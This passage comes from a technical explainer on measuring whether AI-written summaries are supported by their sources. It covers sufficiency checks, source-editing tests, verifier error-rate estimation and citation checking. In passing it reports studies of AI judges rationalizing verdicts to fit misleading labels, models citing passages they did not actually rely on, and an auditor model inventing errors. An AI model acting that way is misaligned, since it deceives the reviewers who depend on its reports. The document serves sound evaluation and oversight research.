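A verifier could also check whether the passages it has found are enough to decide the claim either way. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

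A sufficiency check tests whether the source contains enough information to answer a question, so unlike an entailment model, it doesn't need a proposed answer. This makes it useful for the claim about bleeding, which the entailment model in the invented example wrongly passed. The verifier would instead check whether the source can answer "Did the patient bleed at any time after starting apixaban?", and one night's observations aren't enough to answer that.

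Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched human labels of whether the context was sufficient on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. An entailment model managed 83%, even though it also received the correct answers. The sample is small, but the result suggests a model can judge sufficiency without marked passages. They also found that the large models of the time often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. A verifier may therefore need a separate sufficiency check before it gives a verdict.

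Training can make this problem worse. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) used different kinds of insufficient evidence to train small verifiers to recognise when there was "not enough information". Verifiers trained only on an empty placeholder recognised the placeholder perfectly, but missed all 54 test cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but incomplete. Training on near misses, passages that resemble the claim but don't settle it, raised the share recognised to 69%. After the easier kinds of training, most of the errors were claims wrongly judged to be supported. A verifier making this error would accept "no bleeding" in a summary because of note 3.

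Real-world fact-checking systems have the same weakness. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in a recent competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) test judgments of whether evidence is sufficient in a harder setting, where the relevant text is the whole open literature. They collected 718 scientific claims that expert databases have accepted or rejected, such as the claim that one protein directly activates another. On 406 of these claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract experts had chosen, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search. In both cases it answered "refute" too often, because it treated a failure to find support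 as a refutation.

Their own system, ProClaim, searches in rounds. After each round it records the facts it has found, and a sufficiency judge scores the record from 0 to 1. ProClaim stops searching once the score reaches 0.8, or after four rounds. The judge is a very small neural network that uses features such as how similar each paper is to the claim and how strongly an entailment model rates the paper as supporting or contradicting it. Ai and colleagues trained the judge on a different dataset and tested it on 200 of their claims. With this judge, ProClaim agreed with the databases 77% of the time, compared with 65% when it was set to use all four rounds.

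That comparison somewhat overstates the judge's benefit. Averaged across the paper's five groups of claims, a rule that stopped at random reached about 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the sufficiency judge reached about 76%. A sufficiency judge seems to help, but by perhaps 7 points rather than 12.

The best defence of premise 3 is that a summary's source is finite, unlike the scientific literature. A model can read a short source in full, and in a long record it can at least go through every note from the relevant dates. Marked evidence also helps less than it might seem to, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 60.3% when given an expert-chosen abstract, although the databases draw on many papers, so no single abstract could settle every claim. An unsupported claim has no supporting passage for an expert to mark, so the expert's contribution is the assurance that someone has read everything.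 Premise 3 is therefore reasonable when the verifier confirms a claim by pointing to a passage, but doubtful when it reports that something is absent from a long source.

### When a judge relies on what it already knows

Language models have learned many facts before they are given the source, so premise 4 can fail even if the first three hold. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving judges false reference answers. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, with instructions to mark the candidate correct if it matched the reference. For a question about a goalkeeper, the team replaced the correct reference, Gianluigi Buffon, with either a plausible answer, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or a random one, such as Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever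 candidate matches the reference it is given.

Accuracy dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy with the original reference and then with the swapped one.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
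| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges could follow the procedure when the reference didn't conflict with their own answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was greater when the substituted answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

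The judge's worst errors came from rejecting candidates that matched a swapped reference. In a summary, the equivalent would be wrongly flagging a claim as unsupported when it faithfully repeats something surprising in the source. Unsupported claims that sound right are more dangerous. If the ward doctor had prescribed 2.5 mg and the summary said 5 mg, a judge might miss the error because 5 mg twice daily is the usual dose.

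*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test of how often judges reach a verdict without relevant evidence. The judges received 300 claims, each paired with evidence for a different claim, so they should nearly always have declined to decide. A judge with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 claims, and 63% of those verdicts matched the correct label. One with 27 billion decided 21, and 81% matched, so the judges were probably relying at least partly on memory. But both declined at least 85% of the time, which is encouraging for premise 4.

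Verdicts that stay the same when the evidence changes can be a sign that the model isn't relying on the evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 could reach a conclusion on about half of the claims from its own knowledge. Slanted prompts changed around half of the documents that the system retrieved, but the verdicts shifted by at most 4%. The paper calls this robustness, though the verdicts would also be stable if the model often based them on what it already knew. The result doesn't show which explanation is right. Zhang's experiment with replaced references, described in the previous section, raised the same suspicion.

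Labels and writing style can influence a judge too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models which of two summaries was better. Both were paraphrases with the same content, written by the same language model. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program, or the reverse. When the judges saw false labels first and were then told the true ones, they changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. Their explanations changed considerably even when their verdicts didn't. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that the judge writes a justification to fit a verdict it reached for other reasons.

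The paper's remedy has the judge write notes with quotations from the texts, and asks for scores and a ranking only once those notes can no longer be changed. Changes of verdict fell to 5–22%, but the procedure also made the judges declare far more ties, which left fewer preferences that could change. The judges were models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the paper reports no confidence intervals, and choosing between two summaries isn't the same as checking a claim. The study gives good reason to hide a summary's authorship from the judge and to use the judge's explanation as a guide to where to look in the source, but it doesn't establish how often larger judges rationalize.

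Premise 4 has two reasonable defences. GPT-5's losses were under 3 points on all four of Lee and colleagues' datasets, and later models may well do better. Also, no model has memorized what happened to a particular patient. But models have learned which doses are usual and which drugs go with which diagnoses, and those are the details a summarizer is likely to invent. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, so it is unclear how far their results apply to summaries. A simple precaution is to ask the judge for separate verdicts on whether the document supports the summary and whether the summary is true, as the prompt in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) does. This at least lets the judge use its outside knowledge somewhere other than in the verdict on support.

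### Altering the source

Anyone with access to a verifier can test premise 4 directly, by changing a fact in the source and seeing whether the verdict changes. For the apixaban summary, the steps would be:

1. Run the verifier on the claim "The dose was 5 mg twice daily" and confirm that it passes.
2. Change "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" in note 2, and in any other note that repeats the dose. Leave the claim alone.
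3. Run the verifier again. It should now flag the claim.
4. As a control, restore the dose, change something irrelevant, such as the time of the note, and check that the claim still passes.

If the claim passes at step 3, the verdict didn't depend on the recorded dose. The verifier might have relied on its knowledge of the usual dose or overlooked the recorded one. The test needs no gold labels, because the person who makes the edit knows what the verdict should now be. *FIDES* (2026) adds that when the passage is fixed and only its content changes, a failure can't be due to a poor search.

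*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) used both absurd changes to tables, such as an Italian GDP of $50, and subtle ones, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres so that Monte Rosa became the higher mountain. It sorted the answers into those that followed the table, those that followed real-world knowledge, and other errors. For clinical text, subtle edits are probably the better test, because people would notice an absurd error, such as a dose of 5 kilograms, without a verifier.

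Larger models sometimes notice that the altered value is wrong. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), about a quarter of the recorded answers from a 14-billion-parameter model gave both the altered value and the true one and said that the source seemed wrong. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters never did this. Such an answer shows that the model read the passage, so it shouldn't count as a failure. But a verifier that can return only "supported" or "unsupported" can't report the objection.

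*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies the method to programs that match patients with clinical trials. When a program rejects a patient, a language model makes the smallest edits to the patient's chart that would remove the stated reasons. The program then assesses the edited chart. If it still rejects the patient, the stated reasons weren't the full basis for its decision.

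Different edits can test the other premises. Planting "nosebleed, stopped after ten minutes" in a Tuesday note shows whether the verifier's search finds evidence that contradicts "no bleeding". Deleting note 3 shows whether the verifier treats missing evidence as support. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) is an early example of using this kind of deletion to test whether models notice that the remaining evidence is no longer enough.

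A changed verdict shows that the altered passage affected the verifier's judgment of that claim, but the verifier may also have used outside knowledge, and its original verdict may still have been wrong. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones summarizers make. A verifier that fails these tests is unfit for use, but even if it passes, its error rates on real summaries still need to be estimated.

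### When there is no source

Some methods don't use the source and instead check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. They rely on the idea, explained in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), that facts a model has learned tend to stay the same each time it answers, while claims it invents vary.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a well-known version. The model writes a main answer with randomness turned off, then several samples with randomness turned on. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with the samples, for example by checking for contradictions with an entailment model or prompting a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. Sentences that the samples often contradict get a high score for suspected hallucination.

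Semantic entropy measures disagreement over the meaning of whole answers. The program collects several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, using an entailment model to check that each implies the other. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum is over all groups. Suppose a model that has never seen the three notes is asked ten times, "What dose of apixaban did the patient start?" If it answers 5 mg twice daily nine times and 2.5 mg once, the entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and an even split among five doses would give 1.61.

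The low value shows that the model's answer is stable. The answer reflects the drug's usual dose, and the model would give the same answers about a patient taking 2.5 mg.

These methods can detect errors that vary between samples, but they fail on errors that a model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Existing methods reached up to about 90% on varying errors. On repeated errors, semantic entropy did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar 58% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions that models state with confidence.

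For grounding, entropy has a more basic problem than a poor detection rate, which is that it is calculated without the source. If someone changes the dose in note 2 and the model never sees the note, the ten answers and their entropy stay the same, but the claim goes from supported to unsupported. No score computed from the answers alone could reflect that change, however many samples it used.

If the model does have the source when it writes each sample, disagreement between samples is a useful but rough hint that a passage may be hard to interpret. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms from clinical notes, used a related measure of the model's uncertainty to flag 571 doubtful negative findings, and only 53 of them (9.3%) were wrong. Agreement is no more reliable as a sign of support, since a model that misreads note 3 as covering the whole stay could write "no bleeding" in every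 sample.

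## How to measure a verifier's errors with few human labels or none

A verifier's verdicts alone don't reveal how many of them are wrong. A recent comparison on scientific citations suggests that agreement among several verifiers is a poor sign that they are right about unsupported claims, which matter most.

### Five verifiers on the same citations

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, checked answers that four open language models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families wrote from scientific papers. The models worked either with the published prompts of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or without such a system. The researchers treated each sentence with a citation as a claim and the cited passage as its source. Five verifiers judged the same outputs: AttrScore-3B (a small model trained to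 judge citations), the entailment model DeBERTa-NLI, GPT-4o, the evaluation toolkit RAGAS, and OpenScholar's own checking step.

The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest. The 3% comes from models working without a review system, so the range slightly overstates how much the verifiers differ. On a fixed set of 300 cited sentences, AttrScore flagged 4.3%, GPT-4o 6.7% and DeBERTa 17.7%, which is still a fourfold difference.

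Goo and colleagues compared flags using negative-specific agreement, which is twice the number of claims that both verifiers flag, divided by the total number of flags the two raise. It was only 0.27 to 0.30 between pairs of these three verifiers, while the equivalent agreement on supported claims was 0.90 to 0.96. Based on the percentages, AttrScore flagged 13 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, with 5 in common, so their agreement was 10/33, or 0.30.

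Differences in strictness explain part of this. DeBERTa flagged 53 sentences, so its agreement with AttrScore could have been at most 0.39, even if it had flagged all 13 sentences that AttrScore did. It flagged 9 of them, for an agreement of 0.27. AttrScore and GPT-4o, however, could have reached 0.79 given how many sentences each flagged. They differ in which sentences they flag, although with so few flags the 95% interval for their agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

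### Why equally good verifiers flag different claims

Goo and colleagues also tested the verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a scientific fact-checking dataset. In the table, specificity is the catch rate, and recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, so the false-flag rate is 1 minus recall.

| Verifier | Recall on supported claims | Specificity | ROC-AUC (95% interval) |
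|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.88 (0.84–0.93) |
| OpenScholar's check | 0.50 | 0.92 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | – |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |

ROC-AUC is the AUROC measure from the previous section, applied here to supported and unsupported claims. The three intervals overlap, so the test found no clear difference in how well the verifiers separate the two groups. Their recall and specificity differ because each verifier has its own cut-off. A lower cut-off would make GPT-4o more lenient, and a higher one would make AttrScore stricter.

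Two verifiers can have the same AUC and flag the same number of claims, yet flag entirely different ones. Suppose a summary has two unsupported claims, about an allergy and about bleeding, and two supported ones, about the drug and its dose. From most to least suspicious, verifier A ranks them allergy, dose, bleeding, drug, and verifier B ranks them bleeding, drug, allergy, dose. There are four ways to pair an unsupported claim with a supported one, and each verifier ranks the unsupported claim as more suspicious in three of them, so both have an AUC of 0.75. If each flags its top two claims, A flags the allergy and the dose, while B flags the bleeding and the drug.

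GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may be more accurate. In the closest follow-up, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 citations in a report with planted errors. On whether the source supported the claim, the judges' F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and wrongly accepted citations) ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping intervals. Leung and colleagues report that judges with similar F1 scores still differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. Six models produced the initial reference labels and a person then reviewed them, so errors that all six shared may have survived.

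*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports better results. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast each agreed with one human annotator on at least 90% of 101 claims, and Gemini missed none of the 46 that the annotator considered unsupported. GPT-5.2 was stricter than another annotator, flagging 12 claims that the person accepted. But the researchers chose the claims so that Gemini had passed about half of them, which inflates its catch rate. Finding no unsupported claims among 50 that Gemini passed is compatible with up to about 6% of passed claims being unsupported. If Gemini normally passed 90% of claims, it could miss more than a third of the unsupported ones.

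Neither study repeats the comparison of flags on identical outputs. Newer judges seem to agree with people more often, but they still differ in strictness.

### Working back from the flagged share

If a verifier's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the share of claims it flags. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, C the catch rate and F the false-flag rate. The verifier flags a fraction C of the unsupported claims and a fraction F of the rest, so the flagged share is

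q = C·u + F·(1 − u).

Solving for u gives

u = (q − F) / (C − F).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimating C and F from a human-labelled sample. In the first section's invented table, the verifier flagged 11.5% of claims, with C = 70% and F = 5%. The formula gives (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 10%, which is the true share.

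The formula fails badly when the error rates come from a different kind of text. Suppose 5% of the 300 cited sentences were unsupported and the verifiers' SciFact error rates still applied. AttrScore would flag 0.54 × 5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 12%, and GPT-4o would flag 0.92 × 5% + 0.54 × 95%, or about 56%. The table compares these predictions with the actual flags and gives the value of u calculated from the actual flags.

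| Verifier | Predicted share flagged | Actual share flagged | Resulting u |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 12% | 4.3% | −13% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 6.7% | −124% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 76% | 17.7% | −260% |

A negative share is impossible, so the error rates must have changed between SciFact and the models' answers. If 5% of the sentences were unsupported, GPT-4o's false-flag rate on the models' answers could be at most about 7%, compared with 54% on SciFact. A likely reason is that a model given the passage tends to stay close to its wording, which makes supported claims easy to recognise. Goo and colleagues cite the SciFact results when they attribute much of the strict verifiers' higher rates to false flags. They may be right, but we can't tell from those results how many flags were false.

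If the invented verifier's false-flag rate were really 8% instead of 5%, the corrected share would fall from 10% to 5.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when C is only slightly higher than F, because the formula divides by their difference.

A verifier's error rate can shift even between similar tasks. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and a human annotator used the same guide to classify claims about three cities. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 for Hanoi, 0.71 for Chicago and 0.62 for Paris. But they ranked the systems by error rate in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.96. Verifiers may therefore be more reliable for comparing summarizers than for estimating how many errors each one makes.

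### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues propose setting the verifier's cut-off with a method called split-conformal calibration. It requires a set of claims that people have labelled unsupported, and a tolerance α, the share of unsupported claims that the user is willing to miss. With n such claims, the steps are:

1. Run the verifier on them and sort its scores from lowest to highest.
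2. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
3. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, and flag every new claim that scores at or below it.

With 99 labelled cases and a tolerance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new unsupported claim comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. In 90 of these positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the verifier flags the claim with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the verifier is or how its scores are distributed, but a poor verifier has to flag many more supported claims to meet it.

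The "+ 1" matters when labels are few. With 25 cases and a 90% target, Goo and colleagues found that cutting off the lowest 90% of scores caught 85% of unsupported claims, while the corrected rule caught 92%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the catch rate of any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. The guarantee also doesn't limit false flags or give the share of passed claims that are unsupported.

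The scores must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labelled cases together with the new one wouldn't change the probabilities of their scores. A random sample of unsupported claims from the same hospital, summarizer and period would meet this condition. The condition can fail after a model update, or if the labelled errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

Goo and colleagues show that a threshold calibrated on easy errors can miss many harder ones. They first calibrated AttrScore on claims paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper. The threshold met its 90% target on other examples of this kind but caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, whose passages are on topic but contradict the claim. To catch 90% of those, they needed a threshold that flagged about 46% of the models' actual citations. The original threshold had flagged only 3% to 6% of citations from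 the two review systems, which left few to review, but its 90% guarantee probably doesn't hold for realistic errors. Real errors are likely to fall between the two kinds of test example in difficulty.

The paper recommends recalibrating on at least 200 labelled citations that the system has flagged. If they all score below the current threshold, the sample omits every unsupported citation the verifier missed, and the new threshold can't be higher than the old one. The sample must therefore include citations that the verifier passed. If 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 99 unsupported ones takes a random sample of about 2,000 claims. At the clinicians' pace in the first section, labelling that sample would take one reader about 80 hours.

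Before flagging a citation, the system also searches the other supplied passages for one that supports the claim. In a test with human-marked passages, a simple keyword search ranked the right one first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for random choice. Keyword search can't distinguish support from contradiction, so the verifier checks the new passage before the system changes the citation. In the models' real answers, most claims that deserved a flag were not supported by any supplied passage.

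### Juries and shared errors

A jury combines several models' verdicts, usually by majority vote. If three judges each have a 20% chance of missing an unsupported claim, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they always make the same errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent AI judges' errors are. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 entailment problems, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes.

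The jury of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagreed on many of the problems, so some of the supposed shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text.

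More recent judges are more accurate but may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

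Wrong reference labels could inflate that correlation, because accurate judges will all seem to err on the same mislabelled items. For example, if 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues added label errors to one of their tests and found little effect, but their judges were much weaker and made far more errors than were added to the labels. They also tested two voting rules designed to account for shared errors, using eight of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of human-labelled claims. Neither rule beat a plain majority vote.

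A jury's majority vote is also a poor standard for testing the models on it. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority of a three-model jury on 97.1% of criteria for grading health answers, but it cast one of the three votes, so the figure doesn't independently confirm its accuracy.

### Estimating reliability from votes alone

Latent-class models are designed to estimate each judge's error rates without labels. The classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each claim has an unknown true status and that judges err independently of one another on claims with the same status. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the true unsupported share, and a catch rate and false-flag rate for each judge. The frequencies are usually enough to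 solve for all seven, except that they don't show which group of claims is the unsupported one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the assignment that agrees better with the majority votes.

The method fails when the judges make the same errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and three judges all catch the same 60, miss the same 40 and raise no false flags. Because every vote is unanimous, the model estimates that 6% of claims are unsupported and that all three judges are perfect. In fact, 10% of claims are unsupported and each judge catches 60% of them.

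Asking one model repeatedly is even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model carried about as much information as one or two independent ones, and that a standard latent-class model fitted to such ratings underestimated the error rates. Researchers have tried to model the dependence directly, as in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), but this requires extra assumptions about how errors are shared, which the votes alone can't fully test.

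Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without some restriction on the judges' errors, any set of votes is compatible with any true share from 0% to 100%. No matter how many judges vote, their votes could follow the same pattern for supported and unsupported claims and so carry no information about u.

Outside information about the error rates narrows the range. If the catch rate is at least C₀ and the false-flag rate at most F₀, then

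(q − F₀) / (1 − F₀) ≤ u ≤ q / C₀,

with the lower limit set to 0 if it is negative and the upper limit to 1 if it is greater than 1. If a verifier flags 11.5% of claims, catches at least 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags at most 8% of supported ones, the true share lies between 3.8% and 19.2%. That is a wide range, but it doesn't assume that judges err independently.

Another approach measures each judge's reliability by its consistency. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small open models compare summaries in pairs. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. Their method, BT-σ, fits a single ranking to all the comparisons and gives less weight to judges whose preferences fit it poorly. The weights correlated more strongly with how well the judges avoided such cycles (0.90) than with how well they agreed with human ratings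 (0.72).

The overall ranking improved, but not on whether a summary agreed with its article, the criterion closest to grounding. There, the correlation with human ratings was 47.5 (out of 100) with the weights and 47.9 without them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without human labels, their method can't tell a consistently biased majority from a correct minority.

### Planted errors

A tester can estimate a verifier's catch rate without labelling real claims by planting errors in summaries. The tester changes supported claims so that they become unsupported, then counts how many the verifier flags. If it flags 70 of 100, its catch rate on errors of that kind is about 70%. The edits described in the previous section change the source instead, to test whether a verdict depends on it.

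A verifier's measured error rate depends heavily on the kind of error it is tested on. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven language models checked constructed claims about court decisions. They accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those about things it didn't mention. A hospital that tested its verifier only by planting wrong doses could therefore overestimate how well it catches unsupported additions, such as "no bleeding". *PrefixNLI* (2025) asks a model for several kinds of subtle error, including wrong minor details, plausible inferences the document doesn't state, and false generalisations that combine several facts.

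Planted errors must not be detectable from inconsistencies in the text. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a test on legal briefs in which the researchers altered a case's name or citation everywhere it appeared, so that a checker couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions. Absurd errors can lead a verifier to report errors that don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), the planted errors were deliberately silly, and a model given too many documents at once reported a "telepathic squirrel" that was in none of them. The tester should therefore check that the verifier flagged the altered claim itself.

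Planting errors can also reveal mistakes that judges share. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives corrupted claims to a jury and measures how often every judge accepts the same one. This tests the assumption that latent-class models must make, at least for the kinds of error planted.

A test of planted errors doesn't measure the false-flag rate. Testing on sentences copied from the source would probably understate that rate, because those sentences, though certainly supported, are easier to recognise than a real summary's paraphrases. Without the false-flag rate, the catch rate gives only an upper limit on the share of claims that are unsupported. If a verifier flags 11.5% of claims and catches at least 70% of errors, at most 16.4% of claims are unsupported (11.5 / 0.70). This limit holds only if real errors are no harder to catch than planted ones.

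*HalluPeer* (2026) shows why false flags need their own test. The benchmark consists mainly of errors planted in scientific peer reviews, but it also includes 1,161 real reviews, and annotators found hallucinations in 20 of them. GPT-OSS-120B caught all 20 but also flagged 376 of the other 1,141, so only about 5% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with just 3 false flags, though with only 20 real cases, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on planted errors reduced its false flags on the real reviews from 337 to 252, which is still far too many.

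### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct a verifier's average over a much larger set. Suppose a verifier flags 11.5% of 10,000 claims, and a clinician labels 400 of them chosen at random. Among the 400, the verifier flags 48 (12%) and the clinician finds 44 unsupported (11%). The verifier's rate is one point too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the unsupported share of the whole set is 10.5%.

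The correction comes from the same claims that are being measured, so the method doesn't require an accurate verifier, independent errors or error rates borrowed from another dataset. It does need a random sample, and it treats the clinician's labels as correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the correction applies only to the summarizer whose output people labelled, whereas C and F could be reused for other summarizers if they stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on such reuse when it applies error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, including a type absent from the labelled set. It calls the assumption "plausible but untested".

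A mediocre verifier only modestly reduces the number of labels needed. If 10% of claims are unsupported, an estimate from 400 labels alone has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Adding verdicts from the invented verifier (C = 70%, F = 5%) reduces it to about 1.4 points. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the verdicts by the weight that minimises the standard error, about 0.55 here, and brings it down to 1.2 points. Matching that without the verifier would take about 620 labels. Kohli cites a proof that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

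These estimates give the overall share of unsupported claims without identifying which claims are wrong. Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to determine whether a judge could replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same small sample. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the judge match the others. The judge gets a small allowance because it costs less, and it passes if, with that allowance, it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistically significant margin.

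*Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies a related idea to 54 LLM judges. It finds that 36 correlate well with human scores, but only 27 also agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other.

Tests of this kind can be misleading when unsupported claims are rare. If each annotator flags 10% of claims, a verifier that marks every claim as supported agrees with each of them on 90%, as in the first section. If any two annotators agree on only 88%, that verifier would pass the alternative annotator test on a large enough sample. The comparison should therefore score agreement on supported and unsupported claims separately, and the sample needs enough unsupported claims to make the score on them reliable.

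## Whether a citation supports its claim, and whether the model relied on it

Many summarizers now attach citations to the sentences they write. In effect, the model marks its own evidence, and a reviewer can read one passage instead of searching the whole record. But the marks come from the same model that may have made the error, so they need checking too. There are four things to check:

- Existence: the cited item is real and belongs to the source.
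- Support: the cited passage supports the claim.
- Coverage: every claim that needs a citation has one.
- Reliance: the model used the passage to produce the claim.

The invented notes about the patient on apixaban show how a citation can pass one check and fail another.

| Summary text | How the model produced it | Check it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily (note 4)" | Read note 2 but wrote the wrong number | Existence |
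| "No bleeding since starting apixaban (note 3)" | Read note 3 and stretched it to the whole period | Support |
| "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily (note 2). Heart rate settled." | Took both facts from note 2 but cited it once | Coverage |
| "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily (note 2)" | Wrote the usual dose from memory, then looked for a note that mentions it | Reliance |

The first citation also doesn't support its claim, because the note it cites doesn't exist. The second citation shows that a model can rely on a passage that doesn't support its claim.

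A program can check existence by looking up the identifier, which is enough to expose an invented court case. Checking coverage requires deciding which sentences need a citation. Checking support requires a verifier, and Goo and colleagues found that different verifiers can flag very different shares of the same citations. Reliance is the hardest to check because the text doesn't show whether the model used the cited source. For example, the last citation in the table would look the same if the model had copied the dose from note 2.

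### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard measures of citation quality as part of a benchmark called ALCE. A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and an entailment model judges that the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise, its recall is 0.

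Precision applies to each citation. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0, or if the citation is "irrelevant", which means that two things are true:

1. The cited passage alone doesn't support the sentence.
2. The other cited passages still support the sentence without it.

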